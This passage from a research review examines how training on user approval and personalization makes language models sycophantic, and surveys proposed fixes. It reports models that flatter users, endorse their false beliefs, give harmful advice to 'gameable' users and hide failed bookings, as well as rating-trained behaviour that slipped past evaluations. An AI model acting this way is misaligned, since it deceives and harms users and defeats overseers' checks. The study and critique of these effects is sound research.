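It did improve the model's results on standard tests. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer, and lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.14, and a model trained on therapy conversations with added safety data scored 0.06. A developer relying on this test would have judged the harmful model less sycophantic than the original. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored 0.13, so the test didn't reveal its harmful behaviour either. This isn't surprising, because the quiz questions contain none of the clues about the user that set off the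 harmful answers.

The second safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of its instructions, which often reduced the harm, but none worked well everywhere.

In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini filtered out most of the clearly harmful conversations, so the model trained mainly on borderline ones. It still learned to give clearly harmful answers, much as P-DPO learned to write empty summaries. Filtering out the worst examples may therefore not be enough if the more harmful of the remaining ones still get higher ratings.

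In booking assistance, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk people out of booking instead. When one user wanted a festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the model replied that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler deception, even though it was shown the error and its instructions classed hiding errors as deception.

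### How close this comes to one person's approval

This experiment resembles per-user training because the person who asked the question also judged the answer, and the model had information about that person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A model that has information about its user can also learn what works on that particular person.

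Each conversation had a new opening and no simulated user came back, so the model learned how to treat types of people rather than how to adapt to one individual. A new user whose notes resemble those of gameable users could therefore receive harmful answers before rating anything. The experiment also doesn't show how much a handful of ratings from one person would change that person's assistant.

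The researchers instructed the gameable simulated users to approve of harmful support, so the experiment tests how training responds to that approval but also can't show how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter even if only a small minority would, which seems right for a model that can tell users apart. However, they also made the incentive to give harmful answers unusually strong, because the booking tool always failed and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience. Real users rate few conversations and are less consistent, so learning from them would probably be slower.

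Williams and colleagues say that repeating the experiment with real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that training on real annotators' feedback has similar effects when less is at stake.

Researchers could instead use harmless misconceptions to test personal training. They could record what each participant believes, train an assistant on that participant's ratings, and count how often it endorses the participant's mistakes. They would then do the same count for an assistant trained on a stranger's ratings. If both endorsed the mistakes equally often, training would have made the assistants agreeable in general. If the participant's own assistant endorsed them more often, it would have learned something about that person.

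### When a model does the judging

Systems that learn from conversations, such as RLHI and OpenClaw-RL, use a language model to judge answers on the user's behalf. Such a judge can introduce a preference for agreement that the user doesn't have. *From Preference Data to Personalization* includes a training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that tests how the instructions given to the judge can introduce this preference.

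The researchers started from a list of 3,602 values and picked 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because they were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then turned each value into a rubric, a set of grading criteria. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also made an opposite rubric that played the value down.

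They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. Each answer then gets

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the judge's preference. If three answers score 7 and a more agreeable one scores 7.1, the agreeable answer has an advantage of about 1.7, exactly as if it had scored 9 and the others 5. As with best-of-N, a slight but consistent preference for agreement can therefore have a large effect.

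The effect in this experiment was consistent but small. Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately with 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite values, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately with 37.9 percent of prompts, so emphasizing these values added only about 2 points.

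The difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. It was still growing when training stopped, so 2.95 may not be its limit. But with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured how much sycophancy automated judges cause in practice. They tested one small model, with values selected to produce the effect.

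The experiment didn't involve personalization, but a description of a user can work much like a rubric. If RLHI's persona for a user includes a preference for supportive answers, the judge might reward answers that validate the user's views, when the user only wanted a kinder tone.

### Warmth and accuracy

Even a preference for a kinder tone may make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more mistakes. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep their meaning and factual content. The models learned to imitate these rewrites, so the study did not test training on approval.

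The researchers then asked questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Several checks suggest that the warm style was responsible:

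- The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap.
- On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They hadn't generally lost the ability to answer correctly.

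This is a problem for the proposal that an assistant should adapt its style to the user but state the same facts to everyone. The rewriting instructions included that separation, but training didn't preserve it.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition of warmth, so the models may have learned to validate people directly, and not only to sound friendly. The training also did not reward accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, but they leave open whether this would preserve both.

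The study also does not show that training on approval would make a model this warm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined quarrels, a warmer tone did not significantly affect how people rated the replies. A reward model trained on many people's pooled ratings might therefore favour warmth only slightly. But a personal reward model could learn one user's strong preference for warmth, and that user's assistant might then become less accurate even if they had never rewarded agreement.

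### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

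An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores corrections half a point above agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement a full point above corrections. If the thumbs reward has 20 percent of the weight, corrections still score 0.2 points higher overall. At 40 percent, agreement scores 0.1 points higher. If a policy initially agrees 30 percent of the time, tuning it at β = 5, in the notation of the formal results, would lower that rate to 14 percent in the first case and raise it to 41 percent in the second.

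The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each of these changes may have contributed. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations found no general problem, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

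The A/B test was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get favorable ones. Rezk and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored answers with the same reward models they had used to steer those answers.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

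The ratings came from ChatGPT's users as a group, so the episode is evidence about training on approval in general and only indirect evidence about training on one person's approval. Pooling the ratings meant that the mistake affected everyone, including people who dislike flattery, but it probably also made the mistake easier to notice, since testers and users all had the same model. If each person had an assistant tuned on their own ratings, testers could examine only a few of those assistants, and a user who enjoyed the flattery would have little reason to report it.

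OpenAI's response included more personalization. The company said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and that people would be able to choose among several personalities and influence the model's behaviour through feedback as they talked. Choosing a blunter personality could protect someone who dislikes flattery, but giving feedback during a conversation might not, if they reward agreement without noticing it.

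ChatGPT could already remember things about its users, and the update changed how the model used that memory. OpenAI says memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

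## What happens when a model is given a user's profile

Many assistants store notes about their users and add them to the prompt. If a model tends to agree with views in its prompt, a note that the user dislikes rent control may lead it to slant its answer to a neutral question about housing, even if that user has never rated a response.

Experiments with profiles provide a baseline for studying training on one person's approval. They show how far a model's answers shift when it only has information about a user, so we can ask how much further training on that user's ratings would shift them. The baseline still reflects some training on approval, because developers had usually tuned these models on other people's feedback.

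### A profile that fits the message

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented people. Every message contained a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. The models received the message either alone or after a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation, or both. Each model wrote a single answer, and the researchers' grader checked whether it agreed when it should have challenged the claim.

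| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Science, maths and coding questions, no profile | −1.45 |
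| Another person's profile | Little change |

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with about 21.6 percent of the messages. A matching profile raised that rate by roughly a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some of this range reflects the models' different starting rates. The lowest was 0.18 percent, and doubling it would add only 0.18 points.

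Another person's profile had little effect on agreement, so the increase depended on the profile fitting the person whose message the model was answering. Conversations, by contrast, raised agreement even when they came from someone else. Personal talk in general may make a model more agreeable, whereas technical questions seem to make it less so.

The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With technical questions in between, it added 3.87 points to the effect of the questions alone, compared with 6.97 when it came directly before the message. With a conversation with the same persona in between, it added only 1.82, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the same information. A memory system that inserts its notes just before each new question would be closest to the condition where the profile had the largest effect.

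Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this a stress test, and the rates are not estimates for everyday use. None of the messages included claims labelled valid, so the experiment can't show whether a profile makes models equally quick to support users who are right.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 queries each, about whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then gave these conversations to other models as context, either in full or condensed into a memory profile.

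Five models answered ten requests for advice adapted from forum posts. The forum's members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
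|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Two of their other results are consistent with this. A model's agreement didn't depend significantly on how well it had understood the student's personality, and long conversations with no personal details also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

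The students hadn't been in the quarrels they supposedly asked about, so their profiles fitted the requests no better than a stranger's would have. Such profiles had little effect in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The instruction to personalize could explain the difference in results, but the two studies also used different tasks and judges.

Jain and colleagues distinguish agreeing with a user from mirroring the user's perspective, which means adopting their political outlook without endorsing anything they said. To measure mirroring, they asked two models to explain a possible US government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student rated how closely the explanations matched their own views, without knowing which explanations had drawn on their conversations.

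Context made a significant difference only when the model could work out the student's politics. When students called the model's guess very accurate, its explanations were rated a closer match to their views than in cases where the model didn't guess, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of this difference may come from students who rate generously and so scored both the guess and the explanations highly.

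A model can become more agreeable without knowing much about its user, but it can mirror an unstated opinion only if it infers that opinion correctly. Two weeks of ordinary questions were often enough for a model to do this. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 percent.

### Opinions written into the profile

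When a profile states the user's opinion, the model doesn't have to infer it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models user profiles containing a strong preference, then asked a neutral question on the same subject. One profile described a committed pragmatist who finds German idealism deliberately obscure. When asked about Hegel's place in the history of philosophy, GPT-5.4 referred to the user's stated preference and wrote that Hegel often seems to "turn insight into fog".

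The researchers then reversed the preferences, so that someone who had favoured A over B now favoured B over A. After this change, 94.8 percent of the sampled responses switched sides. This is strong evidence that the stated opinion, and not the user's age, job or mood, determined which side the answers favoured. However, the sample seems to have consisted of answers already judged sycophantic, so the figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of all personalized answers follow the user's opinion. The profiles also stated the exact opinion at issue, which a real user's notes will do less often.

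Resisting false claims doesn't seem to protect a model from this. Some Claude models were close to zero in the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Here, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0 out of 100 for resisting sycophancy without a profile and 1.2 with one. (The 49.0 is puzzling, because an answer can't be tailored to a profile the model hasn't seen. The automated judge may have been marking down other faults too.)

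When the researchers added profiles, the resistance score across models fell from 86.9 to 30.9, but human annotators' average usefulness rating rose from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. If users rate such answers the same way, training on their ratings would not teach an assistant to stop tailoring its verdicts. The annotators were judging answers written for someone else, and people who hold the opinion themselves might like the tailored version even more.

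On questions of fact, a model can repeat an opinion it remembers from the user instead of giving the right answer. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, put a user's mistaken belief before a neutral question. In their example, the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye, then asks whether it is. All three models they tested became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent, while the rate of answers matching the mistaken belief rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent. Some answers matched even without the belief in the prompt because a model can make the same mistake on its own. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports the same kind of error across several models and methods of personalization.

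*OP-Bench* tested four memory systems that select what to retrieve. Its 1,700 questions concern 20 users with long conversation histories. In one part, the user makes a factual mistake related to their profile, and a score of 100 means the model fully resists the mistake. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with the memory systems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score fell from about 89 to between 56 and 62.

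Overall scores on *OP-Bench* fell by 26 to 61 percent, but three quarters of its questions test for irrelevant or repetitive personal references, so the drop isn't a measure of sycophancy. *OP-Bench* also found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. Attention is the weight a model puts on each part of its input. The extra attention may be why irrelevant memories have so much influence, although a large attention weight doesn't prove that a passage changed the answer.

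### Advice, judgement and debate

Personalization can also make a model less accepting of what its user says. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with invented personas of random demographic and personality traits, without telling the models how to use this information. A language model then compared each personalized answer with a generic one, so a result of 50 percent means the persona made no difference.

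The personalized answers were usually more emotionally validating and more hedged, both for personal advice and for moral judgements. Their effect on the substance varied:

- When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was the more accepting of their framing in only 26.8 percent of pairs. It more often questioned how they saw the problem.
- When users asked whether they had been justified in a quarrel, the persona made no consistent difference to how the models assigned blame.
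- When a user told the model that they strongly agreed or disagreed with a position it had just defended, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4 percent of pairs.

Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role. An adviser can use facts about a person to diagnose their problem, while a peer in a debate uses them to get along. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the role, because the three settings also differed in their questions, what the user said and what the judge measured. A cleaner test would give the same model the same disagreement and change only its role.

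Models that agree with users less don't always give better advice. The models challenged users by pointing to their traits, which the researchers had assigned at random. An assistant that blames someone's trouble at work on their anxious personality has questioned their framing, but it may have been wrong to do so.

The debate result doesn't depend on a detailed personality. In a check with one model, Qwen3 235B, demographic facts alone made the reply to a disagreeing user more open in 83.5 percent of pairs, while an equal amount of neutral text had no effect. Over ten rounds of argument, adding a persona didn't make the same model abandon its position significantly more often, but it did abandon its position more often when its opponent, also played by Qwen3, argued from the persona's supposed personal experience.

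Kelley and Riedl found that these personas didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions, possibly because the personas had no opinions about the questions. The memories in the test by Xiang and colleagues contained a wrong answer, and the models often repeated it. A note of what a user believes seems more likely to cause factual errors than a description of who the user is.

### What a person's ratings might add

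In all of these experiments, the profile stayed the same and no real user reacted to the answers. Most experiments scored a single reply, and in the ten-round debates a model played the user. A real person might correct a mistaken note or complain about flattery. They might also like an answer that suits them and state their opinion more firmly next time, giving the assistant a stronger note to store. The experiments can't show which reaction is more common, or what a model would learn from it.

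The earlier formal results allow a rough comparison between personal training and a profile. Carol picks the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. If her assistant starts out agreeing inappropriately in 21.6 percent of cases, the average in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, tuning it on her choices at β = 1 would raise that to 29.2 percent, about the same increase as a matching profile produced. At β = 5 it would reach 68 percent. Light personal training might therefore increase inappropriate agreement no more than a paragraph about the user does, while heavy training could increase it far more. This comparison relies on the same simplifications as the earlier examples with Carol.

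An experiment on personal training should include an assistant that hasn't been trained on the participant's ratings but is given a short summary of their beliefs. If it endorsed the participant's mistakes as often as the assistant trained on their ratings, the summary would be enough to produce that level of agreement without the training.

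## Changes that could separate approval from agreement

In principle, an assistant can suit its user's taste without endorsing their mistakes. Researchers have proposed changing the reward, what may vary between users, and how and when people rate answers. Most tests of these changes used simulated users or rewards shared by all users, so their effect on an assistant trained on one real person's ratings is partly inferred.

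### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ · A.

As before, A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. To find the smallest correction that works, Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to what ordinary tuning would produce that agrees no more often than the starting policy. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that tuning on the corrected reward leads to it.

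The size of λ follows from the earlier formula for tuning. Let p again be the starting rate of agreement, and m1 and m0 the average weights e^(β · score) of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), so after tuning the rate of agreement is

p · e^(−βλ) · m1 / [p · e^(−βλ) · m1 + (1 − p) · m0].

This equals p when e^(−βλ) · m1 = m0, which gives

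λ = (1/β) · ln(m1 / m0).

If m1 is smaller than m0, tuning already makes agreement rarer, and λ is zero.

Carol picks the agreeing answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs, so in the simple example every agreeing answer scores 0.405 higher than every correction. This makes m1/m0 equal to e^(0.405β), so the penalty λ is 0.405 for any β. With this penalty, Carol's assistant still agrees 30 percent of the time. Without it, the assistant would agree 76 percent of the time at β = 5. Dan prefers corrections, so his λ is zero.

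A developer could calculate this without more ratings from Carol by having the starting policy write a set of answers and her reward model score them. Doing so for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that holds agreement steady on average across all false-belief prompts. Sharing one λ across users would be riskier. For someone who picks agreement 95 percent of the time, the gap is 2.94, and subtracting 0.405 lowers agreement at β = 1 only from 89 to 84 percent.

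The penalty also leaves the starting policy's own sycophancy in place, and it doesn't change which agreeing answers training favors. In the earlier example, 1 percent of the agreeing answers were especially charming and scored far above the rest. At β = 3, a penalty of 0.47 would hold agreement at 30 percent, but nearly 99 percent of the agreeing answers would be the charming ones. At β = 5, the penalty would have to be 1.08, so a developer who raises β has to recalculate it.

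### Knowing what to penalize

The formula assumes that the system can correctly classify whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. An error in either classification can make the policy less accurate. Suppose a user correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, the policy confirms this 90 percent of the time, and the reward is otherwise neutral. If the system misclassifies the claim as false and applies Carol's penalty, tuning at β = 5 cuts that rate to 54 percent.

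Now suppose the system recognizes Carol's false belief but misses one in five of the answers that agree with it, perhaps because they only imply that she's right. Those answers keep their full reward, so tuning favours them. Agreement rises to 50 percent at β = 5 and 84 percent at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem, since neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement and training may favour answers that the detector misclassifies.

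They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used about 400 labelled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores answers for sycophancy based on a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward, then chose the draft with the highest adjusted reward from up to 32 (best-of-N) as the comment on each of 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

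With the original reward model, UltraRM, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, but adding the penalty made them follow it less closely. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

If Papadatos and Freedman had trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it would have learned to penalize any agreement, even with the statement that the earth is round. They therefore added examples in which the user was right or wrong about whether a film review was positive, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

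The experiment shows that a penalty can work against a reward that favours agreement. But one of the probe's training sets also consisted of comments on poems, so it's less clear how well the probe would handle a medical misconception. Papadatos and Freedman left it to later work to measure how much the penalty worsens other qualities. Their method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which outside researchers often don't have.

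A personal reward can favour an opinion that the prompt doesn't state, such as a user's dislike of rent control. A detector that reads only the prompt would then have no opinion to compare with the answer. Even if it could also read the user's history, the penalty wouldn't apply, because it covers false beliefs, not political views.

### Shared facts and personal form

Another approach limits what personalization may change. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed personalization within bounds, and Gârbacea develops the idea into a framework based on who is affected. Form may vary because it mainly affects the user. Accuracy and safety may not vary because misinformation and unsafe advice can affect other people.

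A developer could build this into the reward by adding two parts:

r_u(x, y) = shared(x, y) + personal_u(x, y).

Gârbacea doesn't specify how large the personal part may be, but a cap would prevent it from outweighing a larger difference in the shared part. If the shared part scores a correction one point above an endorsement, and the personal part can differ by at most half a point between any two answers, the correction always scores higher overall. However, a cap also makes the assistant adapt less to harmless tastes, and it doesn't guarantee that the correction wins when the shared part is wrong about the facts.

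Moral and political questions are harder to divide this way because, as Tolety and colleagues note, they have no true answer to anchor the shared part. They ask whether a model should then abstain or always stay neutral. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things that may vary, but emphasis can decide which side an answer favours. An answer about rent control can lead with lower rents for existing tenants or with reduced construction without saying anything false. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot could mislead people by selecting among true facts.

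Gârbacea replies that, on value-laden topics, users should be able to see and contest how the system adapts to them, and the system should maximize their satisfaction while keeping a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Gârbacea also argues that many people would rather not be in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn this preference along with their others. On who sets the bounds, Gârbacea points to legal systems, which make rules through open procedures even though citizens disagree about values.

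This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it doesn't specify how a reward model should score two fair-minded answers with different emphases. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints count under a diversity rule. For such questions, the bounds move the disagreement from the individual reward to the shared rules, where outsiders can at least examine it.

Gârbacea uses a similar argument against the worry that personalization would leave auditors with billions of different systems to inspect. If accuracy and safety standards are the same for everyone, auditors can still check whether assistants meet them. But they would have to test personalized assistants, because training on tone can affect accuracy, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in their experiment with warmer models.

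### Rewards made of named criteria

It's easier to keep agreement out of a reward if the reward has a separate weight for it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude should behave into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. They estimated the initial weights from rankings of answers that a model made using the document as a guide.

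The criterion for sycophancy required a comparison, because an assistant can agree with a user without being sycophantic. The grader compared the original answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance changed. This takes more computation than reading one answer, but it detects when an assistant changes its verdict to suit the user. A version for personalized assistants could also remove the user's history.

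For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the document discourages it. An ordinary reward model could have contained the same preference without anyone noticing. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty and trained the models to imitate answers selected with the new reward. The models then rated texts on a five-point scale after the user had said whether they liked each one. The stronger the penalty, the less the ratings depended on the user's opinion. This also held for written arguments, although the training covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

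They also tried fixing the signs in advance, so that desirable behaviour could never have a negative weight or undesirable behaviour a positive one, and got similar results. But for a single user, constraining only some of the signs can backfire. Ben cares only about agreement and usually picks a muddled answer that agrees with him over a clear correction. If the weight on agreement can't be positive, the model can fit these choices only with a negative weight on clarity, and Ben's assistant would learn to write unclearly. Forbidding a negative weight on clarity too would leave both weights at zero.

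It seems better to let the reward model measure how much Ben favors agreement, then leave that weight out when tuning the assistant. Gaebler and colleagues describe the general principle as separating what judges prefer from what the model is supposed to optimize. A shared criterion for accuracy would then determine whether agreement is right in a given case.

Their political experiment shows a risk of making every weight personal. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument moved all three models to the right, even on topics left out of training. These two weights were exempt from the sign constraints because neither side counts as undesirable. If a developer let each user's ratings set these weights, the assistant would argue for that user's politics, so the weights would have to be the same for everyone.

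The experiments used 89 shared weights, too many to estimate reliably from ten ratings. A personal version would probably have to start from these weights and adjust a few that concern form. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that training may exploit any behaviour missing from the list. They selected from fixed sets of answers, so they don't know whether stronger optimization would exploit such gaps.

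### Questions that hold the conclusion fixed

Developers can also learn a person's preferences about form without learning how much they like agreement, by having them compare two answers that both agree with the user. Suppose one answer is clear and the other muddled. Ana, who cares only about clarity, picks the clear answer 88 percent of the time, while Ben picks it half the time. The weight on agreement doesn't affect these choices, so a method like PReF, which penalizes large weights, would leave that weight at zero.

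The system would have to write pairs that differ only in form, which is hard. Learning a preference for warmth this way could still make the assistant less accurate, as in the experiment with warmer models.

To measure a user's taste for agreement, a developer would offer pairs of equally clear answers with different conclusions. If the user picks the agreeing answer 88 percent of the time, about a dozen pairs are usually enough to distinguish this preference from indifference. For Carol, who picks it 60 percent of the time, it takes about 200 pairs, or more than three hours of work at one pair a minute. A short questionnaire can therefore identify people with a strong taste for agreement but not people like Carol, whose mild preference is enough to change an assistant under strong optimization.

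### Preferences the user can read

Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. That is easier if the system stores its conclusions in sentences. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) introduced HypReflect, which keeps a list of hypotheses about the user in plain language, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5. The model writes separate lists from different parts of the conversation history, then compares them, merges duplicates and drops hypotheses that the evidence no longer supports.

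The list guides both the assistant's answers and its training. A copy of the model that can see the user's next message serves as the teacher, and the assistant learns to predict what the teacher would write. In a test on choosing flights, a 9-billion-parameter model predicted 41.7 percent of users' final choices before training, 74.4 percent after training on the raw history, and 76.0 percent after training with the hypotheses. Making the preferences readable didn't reduce accuracy in this test. Adding the hypotheses to the prompt without training raised accuracy only to 46.8 percent, so most of the gain came from training.

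This limits what a user can correct. If a system has trained on someone's replies, deleting "prefers to hear that she is right" from the prompt doesn't reverse the changes that training made to the model's weights. The developer would have to retrain the model or undo the earlier updates. A simple check would be to reverse a hypothesis and see whether the answers change, much as Wang, Zhao and colleagues reversed the labels in people's histories.

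In these experiments the model, not the user, revised the list. A real user may not recognize a problem in it. Ana would probably object to a note that she likes being agreed with, but "values supportive answers" sounds harmless and could have the same effect on the assistant. Someone who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds might read "prefers practical advice on which antibiotic to take" and confirm it. Inspection works best for people who dislike being agreed with, whose ratings cause the fewest problems.

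### Rating after the outcome

An adviser has less reason to please a client who waits to see how things turn out, as in the example based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate the advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

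For a personalized assistant, this has the advantage of keeping the user as the judge. Carol could still reward the answer she finds most useful, but she would know what happened after she followed it. But the method depends on the simulation, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple one may not capture long chains of cause and effect. If the simulation shows good results after harmful advice, as those by Williams and colleagues did, the ratings will favour that advice.

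A person can draw the wrong conclusion even from a true outcome. If Carol takes antibiotics for a cold, she will probably feel better within a week or two, because colds go away by themselves. She may then rate the bad advice higher than she would have at first. To correct her belief, the simulation would also have to show her that she would have recovered just as quickly without the drug. For a question such as whether rent control is fair, no later event would settle who was right.

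Independent judges could help where outcomes can't. They can't predict Carol's taste, but they can decide which of her claims are false and supply the ratings for the shared part of the reward. This costs more than collecting a user's own clicks, and judges who share her misconception would repeat it. Shapira and colleagues suggest feedback based on explicit rules or on other models to avoid human raters' biases. Feedback from models also calls for caution, because Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's rankings of answers that no human had ranked.

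### When the user asks for candour

Some users ask an assistant to be honest even when it hurts. A personal reward can learn this preference if their ratings also favor honesty. Dan's ratings do, and at β = 5 his assistant confirms the false belief only 5 percent of the time. The Chatbot Arena users who invited criticism of their invalid claims also slightly favored honest responses.

Suppose Carol also asks for candour but still picks the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. A system that learns only from her choices would give her more agreement. The developer could instead treat her request as a rule about the reward and double her penalty to 0.81, which at β = 5 would reduce false agreement to 5 percent, the same as Dan's. This gives her stated preference priority over her clicks. Many people would endorse that for themselves, but the developer should let her reverse it.

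The penalty should apply only to false beliefs, or the assistant may start contradicting Carol when she's right. The developer would also need to check that the assistant had learned more than a blunt tone, since it could drop the pleasantries and still tell her which antibiotic to ask for.
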